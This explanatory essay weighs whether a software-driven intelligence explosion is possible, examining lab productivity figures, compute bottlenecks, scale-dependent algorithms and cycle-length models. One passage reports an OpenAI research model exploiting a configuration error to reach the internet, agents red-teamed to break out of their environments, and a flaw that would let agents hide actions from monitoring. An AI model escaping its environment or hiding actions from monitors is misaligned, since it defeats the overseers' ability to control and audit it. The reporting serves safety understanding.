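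### What the laboratories report

The best information on how much AI research AI already does comes from the AI companies, and their 2026 figures are self-reported.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

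Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

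Most of these numbers measure how much AI work goes into research, and are weak evidence of how much research output has grown. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without finding better algorithms any faster, and a 100-fold increase may start from a very small share. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of the job, but it showed a smaller improvement. Outside the laboratories, a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues would like the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, which would show whether this use of AI has sped up progress.

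### The 15% threshold

Without that number, Cunningham and colleagues rely on a rough calculation for their view that the software loop does not yet sustain itself. In their model the loop accelerates if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. The last factor, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the number of points gained for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, which they put at 6.5. With r at 1, the increase in research effort has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% per point.

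Suppose a company's newest model scores one point higher than the last. To gain another point from algorithms alone, the company needs algorithms that are about 15% better. Since r is 1, finding them at the same speed takes about 15% more research effort. If the new model supplies that much extra effort, the next point takes as long as the last one did, and any effort beyond that makes it come sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this standard Anthropic would have a self-sustaining loop if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

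The estimate of AI's actual contribution starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not conclusively show that AI made engineers faster, so Cunningham and colleagues take the initial gain to be roughly zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Meeting the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same period.

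The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and because research needs more than labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research as a whole, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or roughly 3% per point.

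The threshold could also be too high, because r may be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year that covers every stage of development. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already sustain itself if the full fourfold gain counted, but not after correcting for labour's share. Their conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining therefore looks sound, though the margin is narrower than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

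The calculation also assumes, as effective compute does, that algorithmic gains are equally large at every scale.

### Why the figure is probably rising

The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were almost useless to researchers. The gain between 2025 and 2026 may have been similarly uneven. If all of it came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be above 15% before any correction for labour's share. The 100-fold increase in OpenAI's use of AI for coding is consistent with a higher current value, since a company would be unlikely to give so much scarce computing power to agents that did not help.

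Even a figure above 15% might not last, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, the run would still use half as much as before, so overall efficiency could no more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary improvement a growth spurt. They expect the biggest gains where results take few resources to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where verification takes more, such as designing a new kind of model. Because software research is easiest to automate where results are easy to verify, there may be a limit at first to how far automation can advance it.

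Progress could also be fast but narrow. A system might become extremely good at optimising code but stay mediocre at most other work, because the skills that improve algorithms differ from those that matter to the rest of the economy. The software loop would then meet the condition for acceleration but change little in the wider world, unless one of the narrow improvements was a method for learning new skills quickly.

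### Who can stop the loop

Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. The same concentration makes the software loop easier to halt.

AI companies halted parts of the software loop in 2026. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

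OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it also restarted "internal inference" of its frontier models, meaning its own use of them, that day. The pause had therefore interrupted OpenAI's use of its best AI systems as well as the training of their successors.

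Defenders of the software loop can reply that this was a small interruption. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month training cycle, and the pause applied only to one company's most capable models. OpenAI also lost none of its algorithms, so it could continue where it had stopped. Algorithms are also easy to copy. A researcher who moves to a competitor knows which methods worked, and the competitor can use them on its own chips, whereas knowing how a TSMC factory works is much less useful to someone who does not have one.

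Copying algorithms preserves what researchers have already discovered, but keeping the software loop running takes a leading model and a large stock of chips, which few companies have. If those companies all stopped for the same reason, copies of their algorithms elsewhere would make little difference for some time.

The software loop runs on agents that write code, use tools and work for long periods without supervision, and one such agent caused the September pause. As companies give these agents more of the research, incidents could become more frequent. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the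 fixes.

Some restrictions may be deliberate and lasting. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit in advance to a speed limit, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, and exceed it only with specific safeguards in place. They also compare the possible public reaction to fast AI progress with the response to COVID-19, when governments imposed lockdowns as infections rose and lifted them as infections fell. If people restricted AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and relaxed the rules whenever it seemed too slow, growth could stay roughly exponential even with r well above 1.

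## How far AI progress depends on more compute

The evidence for the software loop comes from years when developers kept getting more chips, but its advocates expect it to run on a fixed stock. If algorithms improved only because computing power was growing, the software loop would depend on the hardware loop and would stall soon after developers stopped getting more chips.

### What more compute buys

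Cunningham and colleagues compared models' ECI scores with their training compute in Epoch AI's data and found that a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 15 points. The slope is about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute (a factor of 2.718), so a doubling is worth about 4.5 points. On a log scale, the relationship looks close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. Going from 100 to 1,000 units of compute therefore adds about as many points as going from 10 to 100, but takes ten times as much additional compute.

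Developers have kept paying for more training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. On this slope, that growth adds 9 to 10.5 points a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they add about 7 points, so compute accounts for nearly 60% of the total. The newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it also includes better data. At tenfold, software adds 15 points a year and accounts for about 60% of the total.

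Both estimates of how AI progress divides between compute and software are uncertain because researchers can't observe software progress directly. They estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and attribute the rest to software. If a company secretly used twice as much compute as outsiders assumed, researchers would credit software with gains that came from the extra compute. Data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so this kind of error is now harder to rule out.

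Splitting AI progress into a share from compute and a share from algorithms also assumes that each share would have grown without the other. But researchers may need more compute to find better algorithms, and those algorithms may need more compute to work well.

### When researchers multiply and experiments do not

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 100 experiments a week. AI then gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but no more chips. If the extra researchers can make up for the shortage of chips by choosing tests more carefully or learning more from small ones, researchers and compute are substitutes, and progress speeds up a great deal. But if every idea needs its own large test, researchers and compute are complements, and most of the new researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

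Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. A standard formula for research effort F, with researchers L and experimental compute K given equal weight, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is 1, F is the square root of K times L. The table shows how much research effort grows if the laboratory adds researchers while its experimental compute stays the same.

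| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the software loop. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only the researchers' share of the work counts, so r has to exceed 2 when researchers and compute are weighted equally. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. The ceiling may still be some way off, since at a σ of 0.8 a laboratory could multiply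 its research effort many times before a shortage of experiments stopped the acceleration.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a company could replace researchers with compute, the more its compute per researcher should have risen as the price fell. The data are 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They combine headcounts, pay from financial statements and job postings, chip rental prices, and estimates of the compute each company used for research.

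In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes. A second version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because tests on small models may be a poor guide to large ones. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as computing power became cheaper. In this version, σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

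The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions about the software loop. The baseline uses better data. But if the amount of compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should not have changed σ. It fell from 2.58 to about zero, which is weak evidence for the second version, given the quality of the data.

The weakest figure is the one for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training.

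A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not affect σ, but one that changed over time could distort both estimates. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that companies could always run the same number of experiments at the scale of their largest models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong.

A company would hardly use 90% of its development compute for experiments if its researchers could get the same results by thinking harder. Cunningham and colleagues report similar proportions for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. However, these are averages, and they don't show how much a better researcher could learn from the same chips. A laboratory that runs so many experiments probably runs some that a better researcher would skip.

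Compute was not the main constraint in at least one test. METR gave AI agents a growing budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The budget covered both experiments and the agents' thinking. The agents found improvements quickly at first, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. The result comes from a single run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about research at a leading laboratory.

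A better estimate of σ would require the companies' help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Even if AI researchers could find better algorithms with a fixed number of chips, those algorithms might not help much without more chips to run them on. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much extra compute it needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten.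 Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to less than 100.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

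Extending these curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Smaller improvements bring the combined factor to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this, measured in logarithms.

Better algorithms help much less at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of algorithmic progress. Moore's law delivered about 32-fold over the same length of time, so chips improved faster than algorithms at that scale.

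This makes the past growth of algorithmic efficiency hard to interpret. If researchers had discovered nothing after the Transformer and companies had only trained it with more compute each year, comparing each new model with an LSTM would still have shown steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of growing models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve when compared with ordinary Transformers.

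Estimates of r for software are therefore probably too high for a loop with fixed hardware. The 3,360-fold gain is about 2.1-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, that gives an r of about 0.7, while threefold annual progress would give the break-even value of 1. The 20-fold gain at small scale would give an r of about 0.3. These figures leave out most gains from better data and from everything developers do after the initial training, so they do not estimate r for the whole loop. But they show how much of the apparent return to research may have come from buying chips.

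The evidence for scale dependence comes from small models, the largest of which had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI criticises the extrapolation, which extends the results by about five orders of magnitude and so magnifies small errors. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain for 2023 could be as low as 485-fold or as high as almost 36,000-fold, even with the curves held to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far less time tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, which may explain part of the gap. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than the estimate of how much it grows, because the advantage did grow within the range tested.

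Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale dependence could do to the software loop:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. The table compares this model with the usual assumption that capability depends on A times T.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
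|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the third row, the software loop has made the algorithms 100 times as good without improving the AI at all. In the fourth, the company doubles its compute and capability quadruples, because the new chips also let it use algorithms it already had. If this model were right, the software loop could not go far by itself, while a hardware loop that followed a burst of software research would be unusually strong.

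Cunningham and colleagues also offer a defense of the software loop. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to grow. A company had little reason to perfect methods for small compute budgets when its own was about to grow fourfold. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would look for ways to use their existing compute better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

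This reply is plausible, and the human brain gives it some support. According to the estimate behind Forethought's software ceiling, a lifetime of human learning takes far less computation than training a leading model, which implies that much more efficient learning is possible. But that doesn't show that researchers could find such methods quickly. Compute has grown throughout the historical record, so no leading developer has yet had to try, and we can't tell from the record whether they would succeed.

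Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the finding could even raise the odds of a software explosion. Larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithms possible, and a laboratory that stopped buying chips at a very high level of compute might still have many of them left to discover. Past progress with less compute would then be a poor guide to what the laboratory could achieve. This is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it also supports part of the case for hardware, since the laboratory would need a very large stock of chips first.

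More compute can also make better algorithms easier to discover. An algorithm that saves little compute in a small test may save a great deal in a large one, so researchers without enough chips may discard it. As compute grows, the algorithm's advantage becomes obvious even to a mediocre researcher. Forethought concludes that trying to hold back algorithms while training runs keep growing would be less effective than people had thought, and that a firm cap on the size of training runs would be more effective.

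### Better data

Software also includes training data, which may depend less on scale. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data explain most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, although new algorithms have begun to contribute more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped old methods about as much as new ones.

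These results support the case for the software loop, because AI researchers could clean and select data on existing chips and test the results in small experiments. They also fit the view that new methods depended on growing compute. Patel and Han think the newer methods were valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models without training breaking down, a benefit they could not measure in their small runs.

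It is less clear how far the data gains could continue. Most of the collections were selections from the same copy of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed stock of text. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so counting only the smaller model's compute understates how much the improvement needed.

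### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates what would happen to AI progress if it depended completely on compute. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. The horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

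In their model compute helps twice. More training compute makes a model better directly, and more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

$$g_{horizon} = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_{compute}$$

where each g is a growth rate and γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. With their estimate of 0.45 for γ, and 0.95 for r from related work on OpenAI, each 1% of growth in compute produces about 0.9% of growth in the horizon. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon.

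Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. One estimate is that, with this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

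To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Their horizons rose with compute at a similar rate across families and benchmarks, as the model predicts, though the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. If those diminishing returns are real, AI would reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

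The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so it is not evidence against the software loop. In this model, adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress, and Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a software explosion. When they include human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduces growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The software loop requires a workforce of AI researchers that grows as the software improves, and this version still leaves that out.

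Other forecasts allow more room for research to compensate for slower growth in compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, Kwa, West and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, as companies invested more in algorithms. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth slowed.

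The predicted slowdown has not begun, so results from 2026 can't test the predicted delay. They do offer evidence on the assumption that progress depends completely on compute. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. This counts against a simple link between capability and the size of training runs. It does not refute Whitfill and colleagues, because they measure training and experimental compute together. If experiments still take about 90% of the total, research compute could have grown quickly while the final training runs stayed about the same size.

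There are also signs that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster than the old trend. Kwa and colleagues started from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 model. If that doubled every 218 days, it would reach a 40-hour working week in 2028, about three and a half years after o1's release. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten human researchers at a 40-hour horizon. METR did not make this measurement, and such results tend to come from optimisation problems, so the comparison probably overstates how far ahead of the trend AI is. If AI is ahead of the trend and compute growth has not sped up to match, progress depends less strictly on compute than the forecast assumes.

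### Why growing compute does not make an explosion

Because the stock of chips really is growing, it is tempting to conclude that a software explosion is even more likely than calculations with fixed hardware imply. This confuses fast growth with accelerating growth. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two parts add:

$$g_{effective} = g_{algorithms} + g_{compute}$$

If growth in physical compute rose from its current 3.3-fold a year to tenfold, growth in effective compute would rise from about tenfold to thirtyfold. AI would improve much faster, but after that one increase the growth rate would stay constant. An explosion requires a growth rate that keeps rising, which steady exponential growth in compute can't produce.

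More compute could still bring an explosion forward by helping developers build AI that can do all of the research. After that, if r and σ were both above 1, the software loop would accelerate whether or not the company bought more chips. If σ were below 1, experiments would eventually limit research, and algorithms could improve only at a pace set by the growth of compute. Lasting acceleration would then require compute to grow by a larger percentage each year than the year before, and only the hardware loop could sustain that without ever-increasing outside help.

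## How the length of each cycle changes the comparison

A loop with a high r can still be the slower one for years if each of its turns takes a long time.

Forethought puts the main delay at about three months for software, many months for chip technology and years for chip production.

Each loop also has faster and slower parts. Ord notes that some improvements, such as a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), take seconds, while others, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the most advanced chips), could take decades. Forethought doesn't expect the slowest parts to limit the pace, because it argues that AI will automate the quick parts first, that the resulting progress will shorten the other delays, and that slow work such as basic materials science contributes less to better chips than chip design does.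 The last point holds only while the current way of making chips has room to improve. After that, progress depends on the slowest research.

### An illustrative race

The formula for software doubling times can be used to compare the two loops. Each doubling takes $2^{-(1-1/r)}$ times as long as the one before, so the first doubling time and r determine all the later ones. The table is only an illustration. It assumes that AI fully automates both loops on the same day, that the first software doubling takes three months, and that the first hardware doubling takes two years. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently been doubling in a little under two years.

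| Loop | First three doublings | Ten doublings | Growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, r = 1.2 | 8 months | 1.6 years | after 2.3 years |
| Software, r = 0.9 | 10 months | 3.6 years | never |
| Software, r = 0.7 | 12 months | 13 years | never |
| Hardware, r = 4 | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | after 4.9 years |
| Hardware, r = 4, no doubling in under a year | 4.2 years | 11 years | never |

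A software loop with an r of 0.9 slows down from the start, but it still completes ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousandfold, before a hardware loop with an r of 4 does.

The fourth row also greatly overstates how fast hardware would improve. Its tenth doubling would require the industry to design, manufacture and install chips twice as good as the previous ones in about a week. A minimum of one year per doubling is a crude correction, but it more than doubles the time to a thousandfold improvement. A minimum has much less effect on software. If each software doubling took at least three months, the loop with an r of 1.2 would need 2.5 years for ten doublings instead of 1.6.

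With the one-year minimum, the hardware loop would need about 33 years to overtake even the fading software loop with an r of 0.9. By then each would have completed more than 30 doublings, but chip technology allows only about 20 before reaching Landauer's limit. If software fades faster, with an r of 0.7, the hardware loop completes its tenth doubling before the software loop does.

### What the simple model leaves out

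The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the factor becomes $2^{-\lambda(1-1/r)}$, where λ is below 1. With λ at 0.5 and the same values of r, the time until infinite growth increases from 2.3 to 4.5 years for software and from 4.9 to 8.7 years for hardware. So r determines whether a loop accelerates, but two loops with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates.

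*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for software. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. The tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the same r and a λ of 1. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the models may not apply to an enormous research workforce.

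The race also holds r constant and counts each hardware improvement too early. A better chip adds nothing to a developer's computing power until the developer buys it, and even then most installed chips may still be older ones.

The model's most important omission is the delay before an improvement can be used. It treats progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next, as if a chip that was 1% better on paper were already running AI researchers.

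### Why infinite growth needs vanishing delays

Ord's paper models progress as separate turns of the loop instead of as continuous. He distinguishes the generation time, which is how long one turn takes, from the doubling time. If a two-year turn makes chips four times better, the doubling time is one year, but nobody can use the better chips for two years. If later turns improve chips 16-fold and then 256-fold, the doubling time falls to six months and then three, but each turn still takes two years to deliver new chips.

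This difference determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the modelled level of AI becomes infinite. Let $T_n$ be the length of the nth turn and $A_n$ the level of the technology after it. Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad A_n \text{ grows without limit}$$

The first condition requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total by that date is finite, however large the individual improvements become.

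Larger improvements can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies the technology by $2^A$. It grows extremely fast but has no asymptote, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A loop whose nth turn takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units of time does have an asymptote, even if each turn adds only 1/n to the level of the technology.

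Ord thinks researchers have neglected a class of growth between ordinary exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Suppose an AI system improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times better, and its growth rate is still rising. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it does not become infinite at any date.

In the usual continuous models, where the rate of improvement is a power of the current level, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If each cycle has a minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential without doing so, and this is the normal result for a loop whose gains rise more than in proportion to its level. Ord also doubts that researchers could tell in advance which kind of growth they were seeing, because the difference depends on how the loop behaves later. A few months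 of rising growth rates would fit both.

Ord's theorem gives a reason to distrust the dates that continuous models produce, such as the singularity within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. A continuous model can describe early growth well and still be badly wrong about the last year before its asymptote. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects growth to become literally infinite, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast explosion. Ord points out that AI research would be dangerously fast at ten times its present speed, even with no further acceleration.

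### Fixed turns in each loop

Generation time affects the hardware forecast much more than the software forecast. This shows when we keep the values of r from the race but make improvements available only at the end of each turn. If the technology's level, A, starts at 1, each turn adds $A^{2-1/r}$. The first turn therefore doubles the level, and if r is above 1, later turns increase it by a larger proportion.

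For software, if r is 1.2 and each cycle takes a fixed three months, the technology is about 2,600 times better after two years. It reaches a thousandfold improvement in the eighth cycle, only a few months later than in the continuous model, which took 1.6 years.

For hardware, with r at 4 and a fixed turn of two years, the result is very different.

| Years | Gain in that turn | Total improvement |
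|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 6 | 4.5 times | 24 times |
| 8 | 12 times | 290 times |

In the continuous model, growth becomes infinite after 4.9 years. With fixed turns, chips are only about five times better by then. The gains keep getting larger, so this is an example of Ord's faster-than-exponential growth, but by the eighth year the total improvement exceeds the roughly 200-fold gain left in current chipmaking. The high r has most of its effect in later turns, when the industry may need a new kind of chip to continue.

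Software also has a minimum generation time, most obviously because training runs can be long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that long training runs would not stop software progress from accelerating. The theoretical analysis behind this conclusion assumes that runs have already become much shorter as a software intelligence explosion approaches. A spreadsheet model in the same research note starts with longer runs and finds a larger slowdown.

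A company could use more efficient training to shorten its runs. But each time efficiency doubles, it has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

The software loop could also improve a finished model without retraining it. Forethought thinks developers could implement and test some of these changes in a day, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected ones are equivalent to having 5 to 30 times as much effective compute. That would be two to five very fast doublings. Forethought expects diminishing returns after that, so training time would again limit progress. Ord similarly doubts that a fixed model could improve much by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, because the scaffold is too small a part of the system to account for much of its ability.

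Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate as AI shortens each cycle, then to become very fast but steady exponential growth once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally to plateau. Hardware would probably go through the same stages, but its minimum cycle length is likely to be longer, so its steady growth would be slower unless each cycle brought a much larger gain. If every three-month software cycle made AI 1.5 times better, a two-year hardware cycle would need to make chips about 26 times better to match that growth.

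### Limits on working in parallel

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding more AI researchers shortens a cycle only up to a point. The argument starts from a difference between production and research. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but if two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is almost worthless.

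Trammell uses the example of a factory that makes robots. Even if its owners hired every engineer in the world, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to try next. With a good enough simulator they could test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

He calls such tools parallelization technology, and his model adds them to the usual account of research. Effective research input is either the research effort available or the amount that people and AI systems can usefully coordinate at one time, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory has ten million AI researchers but can coordinate only one million, the other nine million add nothing. Standard models have no such limit, so they imply that a large enough workforce could produce any discovery at any speed.

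The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result is unchanged. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology itself, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

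Researchers cannot avoid the problem by running every experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Many experiments also have steps that depend on earlier steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips or better methods.

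AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without training new colleagues. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. But copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied team. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises, and suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time.

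In a simplified version of his argument, each doubling of the technology doubles the supply of AI researchers but raises the number who can usefully work at once by only p doublings. The loop then accelerates only if r × p is above 1. For software, with an r of 1.2, p has to be above 0.83, so each doubling of the technology has to raise the number who can usefully work at once by at least 78%. For chip technology, with an r of 4, p only has to be above 0.25, which is an increase of about 19% per doubling.

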